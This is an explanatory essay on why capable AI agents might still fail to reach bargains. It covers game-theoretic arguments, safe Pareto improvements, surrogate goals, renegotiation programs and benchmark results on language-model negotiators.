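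Optimists also suggest that the two states in Fearon's dispute over $100 could estimate their odds of winning a war and divide the money in the same proportion. Each would get $50 and avoid the cost of fighting. But war is worth only $30 to each state, so a $69–$31 split is also better than war for both, and the state that would get $69 may hold out for it.

Two AI systems, A and B, could merge into one system that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets. With equal weights, the merged system divides ten units equally. If A's utility has 60 percent of the weight, A gets 6.9 units. Because the weights determine the split, A and B would have to bargain over the weights instead of the units.

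So capable agents would have many ways to agree, but they would still have to choose the same one. Optimists have offered several reasons to expect that they will: there may be a single best way to reason, similar agents may treat their choices as linked, a good agent may not need to commit early, and agents may learn to predict each other.

### Is there a single rational choice to foresee?

The simplest argument that more capable agents would agree is that A can work out B's choice by imagining itself in B's position. If B has only one rational choice, A will find it and respond to it. B can do the same, so their demands will be compatible.

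*Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) objects that this assumes each agent has only one rational choice. If B could reasonably choose any of several strategies, A may guess wrong and choose a strategy that is a best reply to its guess but not to what B actually does.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, reached the same idea independently. Both economists call a strategy rationalizable if a player can justify it by a chain of beliefs that never attributes an irrational choice to anyone. In the ten-unit game, A can justify demanding 7 as follows:

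- A expects B to demand 3.
- A thinks B will do so because B expects A to demand 7.
- A thinks B expects this because B thinks A expects B to demand 3, and so on.

B can justify demanding 7 by the same chain with the roles reversed. Both agents are rational, each knows the other is rational, and each knows the other knows it, yet their demands add up to 14. Similar chains justify every demand from 1 to 9.

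The agents may also need to know each other's beliefs. In 1995, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whom DiGiovanni quotes, thought it implausible that players' beliefs about each other's strategies would be common knowledge. She added that even common knowledge would not make their expectations correct if the beliefs were inconsistent to begin with.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that games require no special kind of rationality. In his view, what other agents do is, like the weather, "just facts about an uncertain world". Knowing what B wants and that B is rational helps A predict B's choice, but A may also need other evidence.

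Shared habits can provide that evidence. Bernheim uses Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without communicating. Two natives of the city go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, so each pair usually meets. But if a native must meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place is obvious. More intelligence would not help them much, because nothing about the problem makes one place the right answer.

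### Can an agent assume that the other has predicted it?

Some arguments in game theory make the stronger assumption that a rational player's opponent will have foreseen whatever the player finally decides. Gibbard (1992) calls this the Mutual Predictability Assumption in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* and defends it against the philosopher Edward McClennen.

McClennen thought the assumption led to an absurd rule, which is to choose as if you were moving first and your opponent would see your move and respond. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. Under this rule, both drive straight because each expects the other to foresee this and swerve, so they crash. In the ten-unit game, both agents would demand 9.

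Gibbard replies that the rule confuses two claims:

- "If I am going to demand 9, then B expects me to demand 9."
- "If I were to demand 9, B would expect it."

A can reasonably accept the claim about what it is going to do if it is sure that it will choose rationally and that B knows the rational choice. The claim about what would happen if A demanded 9 doesn't follow from those assumptions. If the rational demand is 5, B expects 5 and would be wrong if A demanded 9.

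Gibbard compares this to someone who is always right at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but can collect them only by marking the correct total on a test. She knows that if she is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130, but she can't make it $130 by marking that answer.

This defence works, but the corrected assumption rules out very little. It requires only that if B makes its best reply to A's demand, A's demand is also a best reply to B's. B's best reply to 7 is 3, and A's best reply to 3 is 7, so a demand of 7 meets this requirement, as does every other demand from 1 to 9.

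Gibbard also sees no reason why several choices could not be equally rational under the correct theory of rationality. An opponent could then know that theory and your situation, and know that you are rational, but still not know what you will do.

Two agents can't always predict each other, even if each has full access to the other's workings. Gibbard imagines two robots playing *ampeh*, a game from Ghana in which two girls clap and then jump on one foot. One player tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to land on a different foot. Each robot can read the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, one would ensure a match and the other would prevent it, which is impossible, so at least one must fail to predict the other in time, however capable they are.

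The players of *ampeh* have completely opposed interests, but two bargainers can predict each other correctly and both gain, as when A demands 7 and B demands 3. The robot example shows only that greater capability can't guarantee that agents will predict each other in every game.

### What if similar agents' choices are linked?

Agents could also reach agreement by following a logical decision theory. Such an agent treats its decision as the output of a reasoning procedure that other agents may also be using. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates because the copy will make the same choice. In the ten-unit game, it would reason that if it demands 7, an agent that thinks the same way will also demand 7, so it should demand 5.

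The link doesn't have to be strong. In the first example of a clash, A expected 4.5 units from demanding 5 and 5.25 from demanding 7. Suppose A now thinks that B will copy its choice with probability r, and that otherwise these figures still apply:

A's expected units from demanding 5 = 5r + 4.5(1 − r)

A's expected units from demanding 7 = 5.25(1 − r)

Demanding 5 is better if r is above about 13 percent. So even a modest belief in the link would have prevented that clash.

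However, A needs a reason to believe that the link exists. DiGiovanni argues that following the same decision theory is not enough, because a decision theory is only part of how an agent turns evidence into a choice. Two agents with the same theory may have different evidence when they commit, give weight to different evidence, model the situation differently or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. A logical decision theorist that puts r at only 5 percent should still demand 7.

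DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, where only members of the same cluster can predict each other from similarity alone. Suppose there are ten clusters of equal size and an agent can't tell which one its counterpart belongs to. The chance of meeting a member of its own cluster is 10 percent, so an agent with A's other beliefs demands 7. If two members of the same cluster meet, they clash.

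A link between the agents' choices is also less useful if their positions differ. In the concert game, the players miss each other if both insist on their favourite concert or both give way, so it doesn't help a player to know that the other will do the same. They need a common rule for who gives way, but different reasonable principles lead to different concerts.

### Can an agent avoid committing early?

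An updateless agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it learned about its present situation. If Bob is updateless and learns that Alice demands 7 of the 10 units, he considers what would have been the best general policy for such demands, not just whether 3 units is better than nothing. If the best policy is to refuse, he refuses, and Alice gains nothing by rushing to make the demand.

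An updateless agent can take its time before committing, because it can later act as if it had committed early. This would help prevent careless commitments like those of Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which each committed to a standard of fairness and went to war years later. An updateless agent that discovered another reasonable standard could take it into account, provided it would have wanted to do so from the start.

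But Alice may be updateless too. If each agent ignores the other's demand so as not to lose bargaining power, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where demanding 3 is like swerving and demanding 7 is like driving straight.

| | B demands 3 | B demands 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 7 |
| **A demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If each agent initially thinks the other has a 60 percent chance of demanding 3, demanding 7 yields 4.2 units on average, compared with 3 for giving way. Both therefore demand 7 and get nothing. An ordinary agent would back down if it learned of the other's demand in time, but these two have a policy of not backing down.

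Being updateless also influences an opponent only if the opponent believes the agent is updateless. Agents usually benefit from acting on new information, so an agent that claims it won't do so in a negotiation has to make that claim credible.

Becoming updateless also does not remove the pressure to act early. *The Commitment Races problem* describes it as similar to making many commitments at once. Agents that care only about consequences have a reason to become updateless as soon as possible. Since no real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, each must decide how long to think first.

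*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could resist another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. Its author soon found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The revised, much narrower claim is that if both sides race to commit and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposal can stop the overlap from becoming a disaster.

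### Would experience teach them to agree?

Agents might also learn to predict each other by bargaining repeatedly. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever, starting with beliefs about each other's strategies and revising them as they play. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, their predictions eventually become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. It is enough for each player to start by giving the other's true strategy any probability above zero, which game theorists call a grain of truth.

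The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose A and B play the ten-unit game every day and think only about that day's payoff. Each believes there is a 90 percent chance that the other always demands 3 and a 10 percent chance that it always demands 7. On the first day, both demand 7 and get nothing. Each concludes that the other always demands 7, so on the second day both demand 3 and leave 4 units unclaimed. Each has now seen the other change its demand, which it had thought impossible because it didn't allow for an opponent that learns.

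Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), proved that for some games no beliefs and no method of learning would let rational players predict each other's behavior. In their example, two people each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. One wins a prize if the pennies match, and the other wins if they don't. The prize depends on the result (an ice cream, a milk shake, a cola or a bag of chips), and neither player knows how much the other likes each one.

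Suppose A and B each choose heads or tails, and A wants to match B while B wants to differ. If A is sure to play heads and B predicts this, B plays tails. If A predicts that, A plays tails too. They can both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a rational player chooses at random only if it is exactly indifferent between heads and tails. If its preferences could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the chance of that is zero. At least one player therefore never learns to predict the other, even if both plan far ahead.

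Like *ampeh*, this game has a winner and a loser every time. A pattern of 7–3 divisions would be much easier to learn, since neither party would have a reason to leave it once established. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not determine which pattern the agents will learn or how many deals they will lose before they learn it. Even the equilibrium in which both demand all 10 units is consistent with the theorem.

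Two powerful AI systems might also bargain only once over something decisive. DiGiovanni points out that their earlier dealings may have had lower stakes or taken place where laws protected both sides, and that their beliefs about others will have changed since. Suppose Bob has given way in a thousand disputes over $10. Alice can't tell from this whether he always gives way or just thinks $10 isn't worth a fight.

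Bob may also behave differently in small disputes if he knows that Alice will use them to predict what he will do in a large one. Bernheim made a similar point about repetition in general. If players know they will meet again, their separate games form one larger game, and each must still choose a strategy for it without knowing the other's.

### The best demand depends on whom one meets

An agent's best demand in bargaining depends on what other agents tend to demand, unlike in arithmetic, where capable agents agree because a wrong answer is wrong for everyone. The table gives A's expected units against three groups of counterparts.

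| Share of counterparts that demand 3 / 5 / 7 | A demands 3 | A demands 5 | A demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 15% / 10% | 3.00 | 4.50 | **5.25** |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 3.00 | **4.50** | 0.70 |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | **3.00** | 1.50 | 0.70 |

An agent trained in the first group would learn to demand 7, and one trained in the second would learn to demand 5. Each demand would be the best one within its own group, but if the two agents met, they would get nothing. A more capable agent would learn its group's best demand faster, but the best demand would still differ between the groups.

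Competition may not remove these differences. If everyone demands 5, an agent that demands anything else does worse than the rest. But if agents demand 3 or 7 in the proportions of the earlier mixed-strategy equilibrium, an agent that demands 5 does worse than they do. Either pattern can persist, so which one develops may depend on the agents' initial demands.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues make a broader argument of this kind. Developers usually train AI systems as if the rest of the world will stay the same. Once a system is in use, people and other AI systems react to it, so the patterns it learned may no longer hold. As an extreme case, they describe an AI that could predict everything except how others will respond to its deployment. They conclude that developers can't expect greater capability alone to produce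 cooperation, because cooperation depends on which equilibrium the agents reach together.

This position paper does not test whether more capable systems bargain worse. Its objection would also be weaker for systems trained against opponents that adapt.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its willingness to cooperate than the model's size or reasoning ability.

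The bargaining results were more encouraging. When the models played each other, their average demands mostly ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total, whether or not the models were cooperative in other games. Two models that each ask for no more than half will always reach a deal, but with averages in this range, some individual demands may still have added up to more than the total. An equal split may also be less obvious in other negotiations.

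### Reasons to expect agreement anyway

Equal demands have an advantage because more kinds of agent would accept them. Suppose A has no idea what B will demand and so treats 3, 5 and 7 as equally likely. A can then expect 3.33 units from demanding 5, compared with 3 from demanding 3 and 2.33 from demanding 7. DiGiovanni accepts this and doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm.

The advantage can disappear if one agent has less to lose. If A would get 4 units without a deal, then with the same beliefs it can expect 5 units from demanding 7 and only 4.67 from demanding 5. AI systems may also have very different values from people, and some might not mind conflict much.

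Agents with similar designs may also be able to predict each other. In Affonso's tests, the four most capable Anthropic models all cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time. But models from the same developer did not always behave alike. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent with GPT-5 Mini, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Agents with similar averages can also still clash. If two agents each demand 7 in 70 percent of their negotiations, independently of each other, they will clash 49 percent of the time.

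Capable agents might also take care to work out good general principles for bargaining before they learn much about any particular opponent, which would make them less likely to rush into a crude commitment. They may inherit habits of resisting exploitation from the people or environments that shaped them. Aggressive agents that expect such resistance have less reason to make large demands.

Many who worry about breakdowns find some of this persuasive. Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI systems will probably handle such disputes better than people do, but he considers the remaining risk too high to ignore. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict.

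The disagreement is mainly about how confident to be that capable agents would reach a deal, and which arguments justify that confidence. If all capable agents reasoned in the same way about bargaining, they could be almost certain of reaching one. Equal demands are relatively safe, but that only justifies expecting most agents to make them most of the time. Agents may also have to bargain over something very valuable long before they are as capable as the optimistic arguments assume.

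## Can a failed bargain be repaired without agreeing on what is fair?

If capable agents can still make demands that clash, they might at least agree beforehand on a way to limit the harm from a clash. This can be easier than agreeing on how to divide the gains.

In the first example of a clash over 10 units, each agent expected 5.25 units from demanding 7. Together they expected 10.5 units, so any division agreed in advance would have given at least one of them less than it expected. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same obstacle in the game of Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see a coin toss over who swerves as an improvement. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, because each gains by claiming to expect a win.

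Suppose someone offers to give A and B 2 units each if their demands clash. Each thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a clash, so the offer is worth 0.5 units to each, as long as neither changes its demand. Both can accept it while still disagreeing about who will get 7.

A change of this kind is a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues define it for program games as a rule f that replaces each pair of programs p with a new pair f(p), such that

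Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every pair p

and at least one player does strictly better for some pair. The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every pair of programs, so nobody has to predict which pair the players will choose.

### Replacing the fight

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, because it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. Each country can send its army or only its leader. Sending the army is always the better choice, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So by default both countries send their armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

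The parliaments could instead tell the commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. They might pay the commissions accordingly. Each commission then faces the same rewards and penalties as before, so it should make the same demand. If both demand the desert, the result is a harmless quarrel. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

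This argument needs only two assumptions about the commissions. They never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't need to agree on who deserves the desert or know what the commissions will demand.

DiGiovanni gives a similar example, in which agents bargain as they originally intended but honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. A simple version is a lottery in which each side is as likely to win the prize as it would be to win the war. Suppose both states in Fearon's dispute over $100 demand $70. A real war is worth $30 to each, while a coin toss for the whole $100 is worth $50.

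The earlier proposal to divide the money according to the odds failed because one state might hold out for $69. With the coin toss, that state can still hold out, because the toss happens only if neither state backs down. But the two states must agree on the odds or trust the same simulation, and each must believe that the loser will hand over the prize.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent to draw threats away from what that person cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten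 to burn the money instead.

Suppose the agent gives in to such threats 40 percent of the time, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. With either threat, Alice has a 40 percent chance of getting the market to herself and a 60 percent chance of losing $100. But the threat of advertisements gives Bob a 60 percent chance of losing $1,000, while burning money would cost him nothing.

If both threats are equally likely to work, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni suggests making the agent slightly more responsive to the harmless threat. For example, the agent could give in to a threat to burn $99 as readily as to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. A larger gap between the two amounts could compensate Alice for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about burned money.

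Oesterheld and colleagues compare a surrogate goal with two simpler defences. Bob could commit his agent never to give in, but that would hurt Alice, who might resist or make a commitment of her own. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but then he would have to estimate how much her threat was worth. A surrogate goal avoids both problems, as long as Alice believes the agent has it.

The team tested whether language models could behave this way in 101 scenarios. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Success meant giving in to the first two equally often. (In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this.)

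Only explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much worse than two other methods. One was to train the model further on examples in which it answered a threat to burn money as it would an ordinary threat. The other used three prompts, in which the model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. A model that sees the original may refuse to give in because nobody would be hurt. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The team did its additional training on GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

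### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave the agent's goals alone and change what its program does after a clash. Each side chooses the program it would have used anyway, called its default, and puts it inside a renegotiation program. In the Scheduling Game, a meeting in slot 3 is worth 1 to each side, and no meeting is worth nothing. Suppose both defaults hold out for their own side's slot. Side 1's renegotiation program then works as follows:

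1. Check whether side 2 has also submitted a renegotiation program.
2. If it has, work out what the two defaults would do against each other. Here, assistant 1 would pick slot 1 and assistant 2 would pick slot 2, so there would be no meeting.
3. Compare what the two programs propose to do instead.
4. If the proposals match, carry them out. Here, both programs replace any mismatch with slot 3, so the assistants meet in slot 3 and each side gets 1.
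5. If the proposals differ, do what the default would have done in step 2, which is to pick slot 1.
6. If side 2 has not submitted a renegotiation program, run the default against whatever side 2 did submit.

If the defaults already agree on a slot, the program changes nothing. For example, if side 2's default yields, the assistants still meet in slot 1.

Side 1 might worry that being willing to renegotiate will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that it can't end up worse off if side 2's program treats side 1's renegotiation program no worse than side 1's default program. If side 2 doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different, side 1 gets what it would have gotten anyway, and if their proposals match, it gets at least that much.

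That condition can fail, because the "adapt" program gives way only to a program whose code is exactly "hold out". If "hold out" were placed inside a renegotiation program, the code would no longer match, so "adapt" would demand its own slot and side 1 would get nothing instead of 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each side is certain it won't meet such a program. They argue that it would be odd to punish a program for being willing to renegotiate when it otherwise behaves just like its default.

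### When the parties want different improvements

Both sides prefer either slot 1 or slot 3 to no meeting, but side 1 likes slot 1 better than slot 3. If side 1's program responds to a mismatch by proposing slot 1 and side 2's responds by proposing slot 2, the two sides disagree about how to repair the mismatch and still don't meet.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement. They suggest that a party can still benefit by being "dove-ish", which means accepting whatever improvement the other side demands unless a further safe improvement on it is possible, because even an unfavourable improvement is better than war. But a party known to be this accommodating gives the other side a reason to demand the improvement it likes best.

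DiGiovanni and colleagues instead let each program list all the outcomes it would accept after a clash. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't, the result of the defaults stands.

Suppose side 1 lists slot 1, slot 3 and every lottery between them. Each of these gives side 2 a payoff of 1, the same as if it had given in completely. Side 2 likewise lists slot 2, slot 3 and every lottery between them, each of which gives side 1 a payoff of 1. Only slot 3 is on both lists, so the assistants meet there. If side 2 is more generous than expected and also lists slot 1, the rule picks slot 1, because it gives side 1 more and side 2 no less. Side 1 can therefore accept slot 3 without giving up its chance of a payoff of 3.

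Side 1 may not want to add a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, even though the toss would be worth 2 to each side. If side 2 had been willing to accept slot 1, it would have a reason to remove slot 1 from its list and get the coin toss instead. Side 1 would then get 2 instead of 3.

The lists also need to depend on each other. Suppose the two programs would otherwise have agreed to meet in slot 1 with a 50 percent chance and otherwise not meet, which is worth 1.5 to side 1 and 0.5 to side 2. If side 1 added slot 3 to its list whatever side 2 did, the rule might pick slot 3, and side 1 would get only 1. A conditional list avoids this because the program first works out what it would have got against this particular counterpart, then adds only outcomes at least as good for its own side.

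The sides must still use the same rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this does not create another bargaining problem, because a side can make up for an unfavourable rule by changing its list. Choosing a rule is like choosing a programming language, where all that matters is that both sides choose the same one.

### What the guarantee is worth

If both sides extend their lists in this way, each gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome it likes least. Game theorists call this pair of minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, worth (3, 1); slot 2, worth (1, 3); and the lotteries between them. Of these, side 1 likes slot 2 least and side 2 likes slot 1 least. Each side gets 1 in its least preferred outcome, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), the same payoffs as slot 3.

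The guarantee doesn't help when A and B divide 10 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. The efficient divisions include 0–10 and 10–0, so each agent's lowest efficient payoff is zero. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), the same as the payoffs from a breakdown. Two agents that each demand 7 could both follow the procedure correctly and still get nothing.

The guarantee helps a side only if a breakdown would be worse for it than giving in completely. The table compares four disputes. In the two wars over $100, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning.

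| Dispute | Each side's payoff from a breakdown | Each side's payoff from giving in completely | Improvement guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten units | 0 | 0 | None |
| $100, war costs each side $20 | $30 | $0 | None |
| $100, war costs each side $150 | −$100 | $0 | $100 |

The procedure is therefore better at preventing disasters than ordinary waste. DiGiovanni imagines two agents negotiating over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, the agents could keep their demands and still fail to make a deal, but an ordinary struggle for control would replace the doomsday device.

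### Why the agents might still refuse

The guarantee does not require either side to predict the other's demands correctly. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that whatever program a side was considering, extending its list would leave it no worse off in expectation. But the proof relies on several assumptions:

- Both sides know all the payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.
- Each side is certain that a program that doesn't renegotiate will treat its own renegotiation program like its default.
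- Each side is certain that the other won't respond to the extra outcomes by removing any from its own list.
- A side that expects the same payoff from a longer and a shorter list chooses the longer one.
- If both lists gain outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the previous result, the rule for picking an outcome must not leave anyone worse off.

These assumptions can't guarantee more than the Pareto meet minimum in general, even if the programs renegotiate many times with a real improvement in every round. Suppose each side believes that the other will concede a little more each round and offer almost everything in the last. Each then does best by conceding as little as possible. In the Scheduling Game, both sides could end up barely above 1, although a coin toss would have given them 2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs exist for any margin above the minimum,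 however small, in games where the sides can't both get their best outcome at once.

DiGiovanni's research agenda, published in April 2026, examines weaknesses in the argument, including an error in the published procedure that Lukas Finnveden pointed out. The extended program offers the fallback to every program that renegotiates in the same way. Suppose side 2 would have listed slot 1 for fear of getting nothing. If side 1 offers slot 3 regardless, side 2 can safely remove slot 1 from its list, and side 1 gets 1 instead of 3. Side 1 could fix this by offering slot 3 only if side 2 doesn't bargain harder in response. DiGiovanni thinks this repair is straightforward but has not yet confirmed that the proof still works.

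The assumption about punishment may also be too optimistic. Agents that fear exploitation might avoid studying each other's programs closely and rely on simple facts, such as whether a program renegotiates at all. An agent that refuses to renegotiate might then bargain harder against every agent that is willing to renegotiate.

The results also assume that the agents commit independently. An agent that announces its commitment first might influence the others' choices, and advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument still holds when agents don't commit simultaneously, but this needs more careful checking.

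### Larger demands when failure is cheaper

Like Armstrong's scheme for clashing claims, renegotiation can encourage larger demands by making a clash less costly. In the Scheduling Game, holding out originally beat yielding only if side 1 thought there was more than a one-in-three chance, q, that side 2 would adapt. If side 1 can count on meeting in slot 3 after a clash, holding out is worth

3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

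Yielding is still worth 1, so holding out is now better for any q above zero. Suppose side 1 would previously have yielded if side 2 held out. Side 2 would then have got 3, but now it gets only 1. If side 2 can foresee this, it may refuse to renegotiate.

Simulated wars create the same problem. A state that would have accepted $31 to avoid a real war has no reason to accept less than $50 if the alternative is a coin toss for $100. The improvement is safe only if both states keep bargaining as if failure meant a real war.

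DiGiovanni describes two conditions that a party might require before taking part:

- **Participation independence.** The other agent's demand is the same as it would have been if this party had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** The other agent's demand is the same as it would have been if that agent had known in advance that this party would not take part.

When both sides submit programs at the same time, side 1 automatically meets the condition of participation independence, because it chooses its demand without knowing whether side 2 will renegotiate. But it may still hold out because it expects side 2 to renegotiate. It then fails foreknowledge independence, because it would have yielded had it known that side 2 wouldn't renegotiate. Researchers have not settled whether a party should insist on this stricter condition.

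Reading code may not be enough to verify either condition. It shows how side 1's program would respond to a different program from side 2, but not which program side 1 would have submitted under different expectations.

Surrogate goals may be easier to check, because the other side might only need to confirm that the agent's goals have changed. An agent that truly cares about burned money has no reason to take more risks when others threaten to burn it. But this arguably works only if the agent gets its surrogate goal before anyone makes other bargaining commitments. If Bob sets the agent's demands first, he can demand more because he knows the threats can't hurt him.

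Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't certain enough to ignore such risks.

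### Promises that others can check afterwards

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that don't require anyone to read an agent's code. An observer can check afterwards whether the parties kept them, so a court or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce them. Some of these commitments also make a clash less harmful without encouraging larger demands.

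Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example of what they call a token game involves two countries. Melting ice has opened a seaway between them, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or making a diplomatic announcement. Instead of doing either, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. Each pair of choices determines a particular lottery over real actions, and the countries have promised to carry out the result.

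| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2. (The paper lists −5.5 for two navies, but this rule gives −4, which the countries could achieve with a coin toss between joint control and war.) Neither country does worse than in the original game under any pair of choices, and the rescaling doesn't change their incentives. In both games, a country should choose the navy only if it thinks there is more than a 10/13 chance (about 77 percent) that the other will choose announcement.

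The drawback is that the countries keep some risk of war. If they replaced war with joint control every time, choosing the navy would be much safer, and they would choose it more often.

A token game also can't help A and B if each will demand either 3 or 7 of the 10 units. The 7–3 and 3–7 divisions are both efficient, so an improvement must leave them unchanged. The only rescaling that keeps both 3 and 7 fixed changes nothing, so both agents must still get nothing when their demands clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a token game can't help in any two-player game where the players might reach at least two different efficient pairs of payoffs.

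What the parties can promise affects how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a safe improvement exists.

| Promise | Difficulty of deciding whether an improvement exists |
|---|---|
| Not to take certain actions ("disarmament") | NP-complete |
| To follow the result of a token game, using lotteries | Solvable in polynomial time |
| One party reveals what it would have done and promises to do something else instead | NP-hard |
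| All parties reveal what they would have done and jointly promise to do something else instead | Solvable in polynomial time |

A polynomial-time method remains practical for fairly large games because its running time grows only as a fixed power of the game's size. Nobody has found such a method for NP-complete or NP-hard problems. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already shown that finding safe instructions for representatives, like those in the desert example, is NP-complete.

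The joint promise in the last row is the most powerful, since it can improve on any inefficient outcome. But each party must prove what it would have done, and the parties may again demand more because failure would hurt them less.

### Selling the waste

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the parties trade with an outsider. The scheme works in the earlier example, where two agents each randomly demand 30 or 70 of 100 units, if the agents can transfer units like money. Without the scheme, each agent expects 30 units, and they waste an average of 40 because their demands clash or leave units unclaimed.

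Suppose the agents promise to collect all 100 units every time and pay an outsider whatever they would otherwise have wasted. If both demand 70, the outsider gets 100 and each agent gets nothing, just as before. If both demand 30, the outsider gets the 40 units that nobody claimed. An outsider who correctly predicts how often this will happen would pay up to 40 units in advance for these payments. If the agents split that price equally, each expects 50 units instead of 30. Each agent still loses as much from a clash as before, so neither has a reason to change its demand.

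The outsider must not be able to influence the agents' choices, because a clash is worth 100 units to whoever buys the right. The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Neither agent may learn the price until they have made their demands, since the price could reveal what the outsider expects them to do. Two separate pairs of agents could avoid the need for predictions if each pair agreed to give the other whatever it would have wasted.

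Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested simpler kinds of improvement on randomly generated two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Payments between the players made improvements through token games much more common and more valuable, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they let either player claim more of the gains.

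## How often do today's AI agents miss deals that were available?

Most of today's AI negotiators are language models that exchange offers and messages, usually about a price. They can't make binding promises or read each other's programs, as safe Pareto improvements assume agents can. Researchers have run tens of thousands of these negotiations, and in most tests the agents closed more than 90 percent of the possible deals.

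### How many deals fail

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The most the buyer could pay and the least the seller could take were secret, and the two had ten rounds to agree. A deal was possible for 400 of the products, or 10,000 of the 15,000 negotiations. The agents missed about 6 percent of these deals. As buyers, o3 missed 2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.6 percent.

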